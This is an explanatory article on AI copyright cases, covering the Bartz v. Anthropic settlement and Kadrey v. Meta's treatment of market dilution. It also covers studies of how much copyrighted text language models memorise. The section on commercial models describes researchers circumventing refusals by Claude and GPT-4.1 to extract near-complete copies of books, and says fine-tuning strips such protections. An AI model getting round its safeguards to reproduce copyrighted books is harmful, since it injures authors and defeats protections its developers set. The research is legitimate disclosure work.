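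In early September 2025, Alsup delayed approving the deal because he had questions about how authors and publishers would share the money. He gave preliminary approval on September 25, according to AI Law Wiki, and then left active service. Martínez-Olguín heard objections on May 14, 2026, and granted final approval on July 20.

Owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%, by April. Claim rates in class actions are usually far lower. Owners of 1,802 works opted out on time. The court received 54 objections and comments and overruled every objection. Several objectors wanted the list to include unregistered books, and others wanted Anthropic to delete its models or stop training on scanned books. The judge replied that people whose books were not on the list had no standing to object and had not given up any claims.

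Many authors resented sharing the money with their publishers. The default for most books is an equal split, but a publishing contract may set different shares, and a court-appointed special master settles disputes. Writer Beware, a site that warns writers about bad deals in publishing, calculated in its *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) that Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stood to receive about $21 million before costs. It also quoted an author whose first publisher had failed to register three of her books. She got nothing for those and had to share the payment for the two it did register.

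The class's lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund. She also cut the payment for each of the three class representatives from the requested $50,000 to $15,000. Writer Beware put the payment for each claimed work at about $3,127 after fees and costs. This is slightly more than the gross figure in the table because nobody claimed 9% of the works on the list.

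Two appeals in August 2026 concerned only the lawyers' fees, which the judge had reserved for the lawyers she recognised as class counsel. *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the appeals came from law firms that had represented publishers and authors. A class member then filed a third appeal, objecting to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things.

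The administrators went ahead with the payments and scheduled the first round, about 70% of each award, for the week of November 23, 2026, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts that first payment at $2,203.56 a work. The rest depends on Anthropic's remaining deposits, and the company must deposit more within 30 days of its stock market listing, which took place in mid-November.

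### What Anthropic bought with the money

The settlement releases Anthropic from claims over what it did with the listed books before August 25, 2025, including downloading, storing, scanning and training on them. The release does not cover anything Claude has written or anything Anthropic does after that date.

A novelist might have one book on the settlement's list and another left off because the publisher never registered it. For the listed book, the novelist shares about $3,000 with the publisher and can no longer sue over the pirated file or past training. The novelist can still sue if Claude recited a chapter of it to a user in 2024 or if Anthropic trains a new model on it in 2026, though Alsup's training ruling would help the company in the second case.

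The novelist receives nothing for the unregistered book but keeps the right to sue over it. That right is worth little in practice. Without timely registration the novelist can't get statutory damages, and the actual loss from one pirated copy may be the price of one book. The novelist would also have to get past the three-year time limit for copyright claims, and Anthropic downloaded its copies in 2021 and 2022.

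Anthropic paid for its past conduct and did not get a licence. This is the main difference from the proposed Google Books settlement, which a judge rejected in 2011 partly because it would have released future claims. The $3,000 figure is a poor guide to the price of a training licence, because the authors had already lost on training when they negotiated and the sum mostly reflects the risk from the piracy claims.

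Anthropic also has to destroy the original files from the two shadow libraries and any copies that came from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It does not have to destroy any model. The company stated in the agreement that no part of either library was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The statement does not mention Books3. The June order found that engineers had trained models on portions of both shadow libraries, so by Anthropic's account those models never reached customers. AP (2026) nonetheless reported that the company had used the pirated copies to train Claude.

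### Questions the settlement left without an answer

Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case with prejudice, so the same parties can't bring the same claims again. No jury decided whether Anthropic had infringed by downloading the books, or whether it had done so wilfully. Nobody determined what else its engineers had copied from the library. Alsup had said the evidence on that point was too thin for a ruling.

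The Ninth Circuit never reviewed the June order either. Anthropic had won on training and scanning, and after settling the rest it had no reason to appeal. The authors had given up their right to reopen the fair use rulings in exchange for payment. The appeals that followed were about fees and the terms of the deal, not fair use. *Kadrey* could not readily lead to an appellate ruling on fair use, because the torrenting claim kept that case open in the trial court.

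That leaves two trial judges in the same district with different views on pirated sources. The settlement shows developers how much a store of pirated books can cost, which may influence them more than a ruling would, but it doesn't show whether they would have won.

### Later suits over pirated copies

Other copyright owners can also follow *Bartz* and sue over pirated downloads. They don't have to show that training isn't fair use or that a chatbot has repeated their work, and they can claim statutory damages if they registered in time.

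About 100 authors and publishers who had opted out of the settlement filed a group of lawsuits in 2026, Writer Beware reported. Judge Martínez-Olguín let two of them, the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author Jordi Castells, opt out after the deadline. Castells had never received the notice. Esquivel, who speaks Spanish, could not understand the English notice, and she had a stroke that February.

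Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) pointed to two separate lawsuits, one by the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul and one by the journalist John Carreyrou. Carreyrou and five other writers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity in December 2025. They chose not to bring a class action and complained that the Anthropic settlement had paid about 2% of the statutory maximum.

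Music publishers learned from the *Bartz* evidence that Anthropic had used torrents, and in January 2026 they sued the company again, this time over pirated copies. They listed more than 20,000 songs and asked for over $3 billion, twice what the book owners had accepted. Anthropic can argue again in all of these cases that the downloads were fair use, and it can now cite Chhabria's opinion.

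## Kadrey v. Meta and the dispute over market harm, 2025

Judge Alsup took one paragraph of the *Bartz* order to dismiss the concern that AI would flood the market with competing books. Two days later, on June 25, 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California spent about a third of his forty-page opinion in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) on the same concern. He also ruled that the developer's training was fair use, but added that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances". He wrote that Meta had won because these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments" and offered no evidence for the right one.

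### Thirteen authors against Llama

The plaintiffs were thirteen writers, most of them known for fiction. Their books included Sarah Silverman's comic memoir *The Bedwetter*, Junot Díaz's novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao* and Rachel Louise Snyder's *No Visible Bruises*, a non-fiction book about domestic violence. They sued Meta over Llama, its family of language models, which the public can download for free. Meta released Llama 1 in February 2023, Llama 2 that July and Llama 3 in April 2024. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

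About two-thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Books made up a much smaller share, but Meta's staff wanted them badly because models learn to handle long passages from long, consistent, well-written text.

Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Its negotiators found that individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the right to license books for AI training, and that no organisation sold these rights collectively. Some publishers ignored Meta, and only one quoted a price. In spring 2023, after staff took the matter to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books it had downloaded from LibGen. It gave up on licensing once it confirmed that LibGen held most of the books that certain publishers could have licensed.

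Chhabria found the training highly transformative because Llama's uses are so unlike reading a novel. Meta also argued that it had used the books only for their statistical patterns, which nobody owns, much as Accolade had copied Sega's programs only to learn how the console worked. Chhabria rejected this argument because writers express themselves through word choice, word order and syntax, so Meta had trained Llama on the expression that copyright protects. Google's book search would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, whereas Llama needs good prose. This point did little damage to Meta's case under the second fair use factor, but Chhabria used it again when he turned to competition.

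Because Meta's purpose differed so much from the authors', he held that they could defeat fair use only by winning decisively on the fourth factor, harm to the market for their books. At Meta's suggestion, he ruled on the thirteen authors' own claims before considering a class action, so the ruling does not bind anyone else whose books Meta used.

### Three kinds of market harm

Authors have claimed three kinds of loss from training. A model might reproduce their books. Developers might use the books without buying a licence. Or the model might help people write competing books that copy none of theirs, which is market dilution. Alsup, Chhabria and the U.S. Copyright Office took these positions on them:

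| Alleged harm | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces the book | Would make "a different case", but the authors alleged none | Counts, but Llama reproduced too little | Counts if users can readily get the text |
| Lost licence fees | Do not count | Do not count | Count where licences are available or likely to be |
| Market dilution | Does not count | Counts, but the authors had no evidence | Counts |

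The Copyright Office published its views, which do not bind any court, in a "pre-publication version" on May 9, 2025. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the next day, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *US Copyright Office Issues Report Addressing Use of Copyrighted Material* (2025).

Reproduction is the least controversial of the three. If a chatbot recited *The Bedwetter* on request, some people would read it there instead of buying it. Meta's expert tried prompts designed to make Llama recite its training data and never got more than 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests on the version most prone to reciting, but conceded that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of a book. Chhabria compared this with *Google Books*, where the Second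 Circuit had tolerated scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book. His finding covers only these books and models. Meta had also trained Llama to suppress memorised text, which other developers may do less well.

The U.S. Copyright Office would count two further kinds of lost sale. Some chatbots look up current articles and summarise them, and readers satisfied with the summary will not pay for the article. Some companies write datasets specifically for training AI, and they lose a sale of their only product when a developer copies a dataset without paying.

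### Lost licence fees and the circularity objection

The thirteen authors focused mostly on licence fees. They argued that if Meta had not taken their books, it would have had to pay to train on them, so they lost the fees it saved.

This argument could be made against every fair use. If a critic quotes three paragraphs of a novel in a review, the novelist could say that she would have sold permission for £50 and has therefore lost £50. But she was entitled to that fee only if the quotation was not fair use, so a court that counts the lost fee as evidence against fair use has assumed what it is supposed to decide. Chhabria therefore refused to count lost fees for a transformative use, and said it made no difference whether a market in training licences existed.

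Alsup reached the same result for a slightly different reason. Anthropic had told him that negotiating licences would cost more than the books were worth to the company. He assumed that a licensing market could develop anyway, but held that the authors had no right to it.

The Copyright Office prefers the Second Circuit's less drastic answer in *Texaco*, which counts lost fees only in established or likely markets, and it argues that the market in training licences is real. It cites press reports that Shutterstock, a stock photography company, earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023, and that the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million from AI deals that its authors could not opt out of. Taylor & Francis had also licensed academic works, and Condé Nast had signed with OpenAI. The Office says that where licences like these can meet a developer's needs, unlicensed training should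 count against the developer under the fourth factor.

These deals show that the loss is real for some owners, mostly companies with large catalogues that control the rights centrally. Meta's failure to license trade books suggests that novelists are in a weaker position. The Office accepts that if the obstacles to licensing some works cannot be overcome, there is no market to harm and the factor may favour the developer.

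The deals are weaker evidence on the legal question, because a developer may be paying for something other than permission to train. Shutterstock's chief executive said many of its customers wanted images with good descriptions, which help with training, as well as images they had obtained legally. A company may also pay to avoid a lawsuit, even one it thinks it would win. And the market depends on the rulings. If appeal courts hold that training is fair use, developers will have much less reason to buy licences, and if they hold the opposite, the market will grow quickly. The volume of deals signed while the law is uncertain is therefore of little help to a judge deciding what the law should be.

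Chhabria expected licensing to grow anyway. He thought most developers would lose on dilution and then have to pay, and he called Meta's warning that this would stop the development of AI "nonsense". He reasoned that if books are as valuable for training as Meta said, somebody will find a way to buy them in bulk. Under his approach, a developer would have to pay licence fees after losing on other grounds, but not having paid them could not be a reason for it to lose.

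### Market dilution

Suppose a company trains a model on several thousand romance novels, and its customers use the model to write 50,000 new ones. None of the new books copies a passage or plot from an old one, but some readers buy them, and the original novelists sell fewer copies. Do those lost sales count as market harm under copyright law?

Alsup said no, and compared the authors' complaint to one about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

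The best support for him is that copyright does not protect a genre, a style or an idea such as a duke who falls for a governess. If a human writer borrows all of these and outsells the original, the law treats the result as a success, and Judge Reinhardt said much the same of Accolade's games in *Sega*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the New York court hearing the suits against OpenAI that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep non-infringing romances off the market. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) quotes that brief and one from Kang's own organisation, Authors Alliance, which warned that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A judge who accepts dilution for AI may have to accept it for the next tool that makes writing easier.

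CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, made a related argument to the court hearing the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, saying that fair use exists to promote progress and not protectionism. *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), written by Wayne Brough for the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in its subtitle that "Competition Is Not Infringement".

The theory has another difficulty. If AI-generated romances crowd out human-written ones, a novelist whose books the company never copied loses as much as one whose books it copied, but only the second has a claim. This suggests that the harm comes more from competition than from copying.

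Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren missed what was new. A pupil who learns to write well will produce a few books in a lifetime, but a model lets one person produce "countless competing works" with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity. Earlier cases had not dealt with millions of substitutes at once. In those cases, courts compared a book with a single similar work, which could do only slight damage, or with a search tool that could at most show people the original. The Supreme Court had said in *Campbell* that only substitution counts. Chhabria replied that a reader who buys an AI romance instead of a human one has substituted one for the other, and that the writer loses the sale even though the substitution is indirect.

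He also distinguished *Sega*. Accolade's games competed with Sega's without using any of Sega's creative expression, whereas Llama writes better prose because it trained on the authors' prose. On this view, the author's complaint is that the developer copied her book to build the competitor, which a rival novelist does not do.

The wording of the statute helps Judge Chhabria's side. Section 107 refers to the effect of "the use" on the market, and the use here is the copying for training, so the harm does not obviously have to come from an output that itself infringes. The U.S. Copyright Office also relied on this wording, while admitting that dilution was "uncharted territory". It added that AI music can reduce human musicians' royalties by taking a share of the same pool, and that imitations of a writer's style can hurt the writer even though copyright does not protect style.

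Chhabria recognised that his version of the theory gives different results for different kinds of writing. AI books probably won't hurt sales of Agatha Christie, he wrote, but they might prevent "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. He expected news articles, gardening guides and typical romance or spy novels to suffer most, and memoirs perhaps least. The same training run could therefore be fair use of one book and infringement of another, depending on how replaceable the author is. He also counted Llama's help in creating new writing as a public benefit, slightly in Meta's favour, although much the same writing causes the dilution. He didn't say how a judge should weigh that benefit against the harm.

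Meta would have won whether or not dilution counted, so another judge can treat the court's discussion of it as commentary. That discussion has still shaped later arguments. Of the 56 outside briefs filed in the OpenAI litigation, at least 44 discussed dilution, according to a tally that Kang cites. The Third Circuit found market harm in the *Ross* case in September 2026. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) reads that decision as bad news for developers, but Ross had trained a tool to compete directly with the company it copied.

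### What an author would have to prove

The thirteen authors did not mention dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. Their only evidence of it was a few pages in an expert's report, citing articles about AI books "flooding Amazon". Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books, at least shortly afterwards. Meta had the burden of proof, but it offered evidence and the authors offered none in reply, so Chhabria ruled for Meta on market harm.

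He refused to presume harm. In *Hachette* the Second Circuit had done so without sales data, because the Internet Archive gave readers a free copy of the same book, and the consequence was obvious. Dilution takes more steps, and he listed what the authors had left unanswered:

1. **Can this model write such books?** A developer could set up a model so that it never produces anything as long as a book. The existence of AI books on Amazon does not show that Llama wrote them.
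2. **Do the AI books compete with the plaintiff's?** A flood of AI romances may do nothing to a memoir by Sarah Silverman. An author has to define the market for her own book and show that AI books are in it.
3. **How many sales does the plaintiff lose, or is she likely to lose?** The effect might be ruinous or marginal, and it might grow as models improve.
4. **How much of that loss comes from the copying?** The right comparison is with a world in which language models exist but developers trained them without copyrighted books.

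Chhabria's insistence on evidence about Llama in particular is open to question. Under the fourth factor, courts ask what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. Other developers also train on books, so an author could reasonably argue that books written with any model trained this way are evidence of that effect.

The comparison in the last item is probably the hardest to supply. Chhabria noted evidence that training on books makes models more creative and better at long texts, so a model trained without copyrighted books should be a weaker competitor. The direct way to measure how much weaker is to train a second model without the books and compare the two, which developers are far better placed to do than novelists. An author might have to rely on a developer's internal experiments, if the court orders the developer to hand them over.

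Chhabria wrote that if the authors had presented any evidence on dilution that a jury could use in their favour, the fourth factor would have had to go to a jury.

### Studies of AI books and their readers

Researchers have since begun to supply such evidence. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre-fiction e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026, about 60% of them romance. The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and matched the results to daily Amazon sales. They classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of it.

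The AI books made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of sales, so on average they sold worse than human-written ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Reimers and Waldfogel, which also found that books with AI-written previews got lower ratings and weaker sales. But the AI books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one took in $643,000 before Amazon's cut.

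A dilution claim depends more on what happened to the other books. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books published in 2023 with books published in 2025, counting only pre-orders and roughly the first 90 days of sales. Among books with no detected AI text, revenue per selling title fell in seven of eight genre groups, so the fall in the average was not due merely to poor sellers joining the list. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the group that AI reached latest and least, where revenue per title rose by 35%.

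Dilution would produce that pattern, and it is the best evidence so far. But it is a correlation across eight groups of books, as the researchers acknowledge. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before it fell, which a steady influx of AI books does not easily explain. The study's most striking figures, a 19-fold rise in the number of books selling each quarter against a 9-fold rise in revenue, are less useful than they seem because the sample contains only books released since January 2023 and so had to grow from almost nothing.

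An opponent in court would also point out that one of the big five publishers supplied the sales data and that Jane Ginsburg, a co-author, has long criticised broad readings of fair use, though neither fact makes the numbers wrong.

Chakrabarty and colleagues partly answer Chhabria's question about lost sales, for self-published genre fiction. They cannot tell which models people used, and most of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs write in a different market. Their evidence on the role of copying is only suggestive. In the 50 top-selling books with substantial AI text, rare phrases found in a handful of existing books made up 45% of the text, compared with 37.7% for the top sellers without AI text. The researchers caution that this overlap does not show copying of any particular book.

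*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports an experiment in which people compared pairs of excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by an AI, without being told which was which. When the AI worked only from prompts, readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers preferred the quality of the AI's writing. After the researchers fine-tuned the models, training them further on authors' books, both groups preferred the AI excerpts.

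*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion paper, argues that authors with distinctive voices could therefore lose readers to imitations, especially if sellers don't disclose that AI wrote the books. That challenges Chhabria's assumption that well-known authors are fairly safe. But the readers in the study judged excerpts without knowing who wrote them, and people often buy a novel because of its author.

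The fine-tuning result comes closest to the comparison Chhabria wanted because it measures how much a model gains from particular books. But it measures only the gain from extra training, since the prompted models had already learned from millions of copyrighted works. It would be most useful to a novelist suing a company that had fine-tuned a model on her books to imitate her. Chhabria suggested in a footnote that training a model designed to write competing works could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one, so the company would also have a weaker argument on the first fair use factor.

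## How much copyrighted text language models memorise

Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word. Judge Chhabria heard expert evidence that Llama could reproduce hardly any text from the plaintiffs' books. Either can be true, because memorisation varies by book and model. Researchers have found a model that stores a few famous novels nearly whole but almost nothing of most other books.

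### Why a model stores a passage

During pre-training, an ordinary sentence may appear once among billions, and the small adjustment it makes to the weights mostly strengthens patterns it shares with other sentences. If the same sentence appears thousands of times, the adjustments add up until the model gives almost all the probability to the correct next token at every step. Software that always picks the most likely token will then reproduce the sentence. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining regurgitation* that nothing in a model's design separates a general pattern from a stored passage.

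Repetition in the training data is the strongest known cause of memorisation. A model is much more likely to reproduce a news story that hundreds of websites republished than one that appeared once, so developers can reduce memorisation by deleting duplicates before training. Fame probably increases memorisation mainly through repetition. People quote famous novels online, post extracts and upload pirated copies, so the training data may contain a novel's text in many places besides the book itself. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that the seven largest models they tested, trained by four different companies, had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both passages contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet.

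Larger models also memorise more, since they have more weights to store text in. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. *ParaPO* (2025), a paper on training models to repeat less of their training data, reports that models tend to memorise more as they get better at predicting text. But researchers don't fully understand why a model memorises some passages and not others, and they can't use these factors to predict what it will memorise from a particular book.

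### Multiplying fifty probabilities

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a work as memorised when someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Extraction is narrower and requires a user to deliberately get the model to output the text. Researchers treat extraction as evidence of memorisation because a long exact match has no other plausible source.

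In a 2025 study, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues took 100 consecutive tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they could read the probability of each token directly instead of running the model thousands of times.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 90%, 80% and 95%, its chance of producing all three in order is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%. Fifty tokens make about 37 words of English, and a product of fifty such numbers is tiny unless nearly all of them are close to 1:

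| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 in order | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00000000000009% | about 1,100 trillion |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.5% | about 194 |
| 99% | 60.5% | fewer than 2 |

A single surprising word can make a whole passage improbable. If a model gives 49 of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 99% each and the other, perhaps an unusual name, only 1%, the probability of the whole passage is about 0.6%. Novels are full of surprising words, so a model that has never seen a particular book will almost never reproduce 50 tokens of it in a row.

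Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. They moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gave roughly 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Coverage, their main measure, is the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage. High coverage does not mean a reader could easily get the book from the model, because each test supplied the 50 tokens before the passage, and anyone copying the method would need to have half the book already.

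### Fourteen models and two hundred books

The researchers ran this test on 14 models and 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Ben Mann had downloaded for Anthropic in 2021. They picked 100 of the books at random, and the other 100 included popular titles, obscure ones and works by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs. Meta had trained its Llama models on Books3, and Pythia, an older open model, was also trained on it. The researchers also tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, whose use of Books3 is unknown. They included Phi 4 as a check on the method because its developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books.

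Lemley has represented Meta in *Kadrey* and Anthropic in *Bartz*, but the results don't clearly favour either side. Most of the models memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B memorised the most, but still less than 2% of most titles. However, it memorised 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of Orwell's *1984*. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the suit against Meta. Each column shows how much of the book the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

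| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

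A language model can memorise an entire novel even if it memorises little text on average. Defendants often describe memorisation as a rare bug, and it is rare on average. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages taken at random from Books3. But a copyright claim is about a particular book, and the average doesn't show how much of that book the model memorised.

How much a model memorises depends on its developer's choices as well as the book. Llama 3.1 70B memorised about 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba memorised 3.9% and 5.8%. Newer Llama models typically memorised more than older ones of the same size.

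The results mostly agree with the evidence Chhabria heard, because the models had memorised little of most of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' books. *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by the plaintiff Ta-Nehisi Coates, was an exception. The researchers could extract most of it from Llama 3.1 70B in 50-token pieces when they supplied longer opening passages. The book collects essays that had appeared in *The Atlantic*, so online copies may be part of the reason. Cooper and colleagues argue that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorisation, since a court would have to examine each book and each model separately. The *Bartz* class did not face this difficulty because its claim concerned downloads.

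The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter*, starting from the book's opening words. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

### Whether a guess could produce the text

In 2025, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested a possible objection from developers, that a good model will sometimes produce the right words without having stored them. They ran their method on text that the models could not have memorised. From a novel published after Meta had trained Llama 3.1, they extracted only the copyright notice and popular quotations. From Coates's book, Phi 4 produced only widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

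A later paper, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), makes the comparison more exact. It tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 5,000 from entries written after the data ended. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it correctly completed 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been guesswork. At 50 tokens it completed 0.74% of the older passages and only one of the newer ones, which turned out to contain text that was already in the training data. A 50-token match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, unlike a 10-token match.

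The same paper distinguishes between how much a model has memorised and how much a user could extract. For each of several books in Llama's training data, the researchers used a later book by the same author as the baseline. They found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But the model was so unlikely to produce many of the memorised passages that extracting them would take longer than the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts at each passage, a user could expect to extract only 12.3% of the novel word for word.

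Which percentage matters depends on what the law counts as a copy, and courts have disagreed about that. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect that under current US law a model will count as containing a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. The lower percentage would be closer to the right measure under that test, though extraction that takes 100,000 attempts is not straightforward.

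### Commercial models and their safeguards

The models in these studies only continue a text and lack the safeguards that companies add to commercial chatbots. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They could not see the models' output probabilities, so they compared long outputs with the books and counted only long, nearly exact matches. The table shows their best result for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from each model, with the costs that The Decoder, a technology news site, reported.

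| Model | Developer | Share of the book extracted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% | about $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% | about $8 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the extraction requests without any attempt to get round their safeguards. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to circumvent those refusals. GPT-4.1 then stopped after the first chapter, which is why its run was so cheap. The team told the four companies about the problem in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When that period ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

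The researchers warn against reading the table as a ranking, since they used different settings for each model and did not try to extract as much as possible. They also mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily. Still, most of their experiments on eleven books in copyright extracted 10% or less. Claude, Gemini and Grok all output more than that of *Harry Potter*, and Claude also output almost all of a second copyrighted book. These results make it harder to rely on safeguards in general, but they do not show that Claude would output the text of a thriller by Andrea Bartz.

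Developers can try to stop a model from reproducing memorised text by deleting duplicates before training, or by training the finished model to refuse requests for long passages or to repeat less text. They can also run an output filter, separate software that checks answers for protected text before the user sees them and blocks any that contain it. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so memorised text remains in the model, and a company that lets people download the model can't make them run the filter.

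A filter that blocks short matches also stops common phrases and legitimate quotations, while one that blocks only long exact matches misses copies with a few words changed. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) found significantly more extraction when it counted near-exact matches as well as exact ones. Companies seldom publish tests of their filters, so outsiders can judge them mainly by the copied text that gets through.

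Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning removes these protections. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, and reported that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning text. The team included Jane Ginsburg and Tuhin Chakrabarty, who also worked on the study of AI-written books and their sales.

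Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the 85–90% figure is invalid. The team that reported it counted any run of five matching words, pooled matches across 100 outputs for every excerpt, and included details from the book in its prompts. It did not run the same test on books that the models could not have seen. In one of the team's own comparisons, GPT-4o fine-tuned on invented stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the team described as near zero.

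This criticism is convincing for the headline percentage, which is mostly a count of scattered fragments that nobody could assemble without owning the book. Cooper also estimates that the tests on GPT-4o alone cost more than $11,000. But he accepts that the longest passages, of up to about 460 words, are real. He also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much more memorised text.

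None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. Newer models might memorise more text, as successive versions of Llama did, or they might reproduce less of it if developers have removed more duplicates and improved their filters.

### How often ordinary users see memorised text

Extraction studies measure what a determined person can get out of a model. The best evidence on ordinary use comes from the New York litigation, where OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its expert searched them for the suing news publishers' articles and found 24 word-for-word repeats, a rate of 0.00012%. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' own experts found even lower rates, and the longest repeats they found were 29 and 43 words. Researchers require about 37 words as proof of memorisation, and only the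 43-word repeat is longer than that. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) quotes a rate of at most 0.00007% for the suing authors' books.

These are one side's figures in a pending case. The 24 repeats include only exact copies of the plaintiffs' works, so they leave out close copies and anything ChatGPT repeated from other owners' works. A tiny rate can also add up in a service this large, since 0.00012% of a billion conversations is 1,200. Still, the figures suggest that very few people use ChatGPT to read old articles for free, which matters if the alleged harm is lost readers.

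The publishers' experts also tried to force the models to repeat articles. OpenAI says the experts used more than 250 million prompts and got part of the text from fewer than 2.6% of the works, recovering an average of under 4.4% of each.

An earlier study, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger number using a broader measure. When chatbots did everyday tasks such as writing a letter, up to 15% of their text overlapped with snippets from the internet. Text that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped far less. The study counted matches with any page online, including stock phrases that no one owns, so the 15% figure is little help in estimating how often a chatbot repeats a particular author's work.

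Some of the copied text that users see was not memorised. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article it has just fetched, even if its developer never trained on that article. In a suit filed in May 2026, CNN alleges that Perplexity's browser assistant reproduced text from a paywalled article. Deleting duplicates from the training data would not prevent this kind of copying, but an output filter might.

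## How courts have treated memorised text, 2023 to 2026

Suppose a model has memorised the lyrics of a pop song, and a chatbot built on it recites them to a user. The developer copied the song to train the model, the weights may hold another copy, and the words on the user's screen are one more. Judges have to answer a different question about each:

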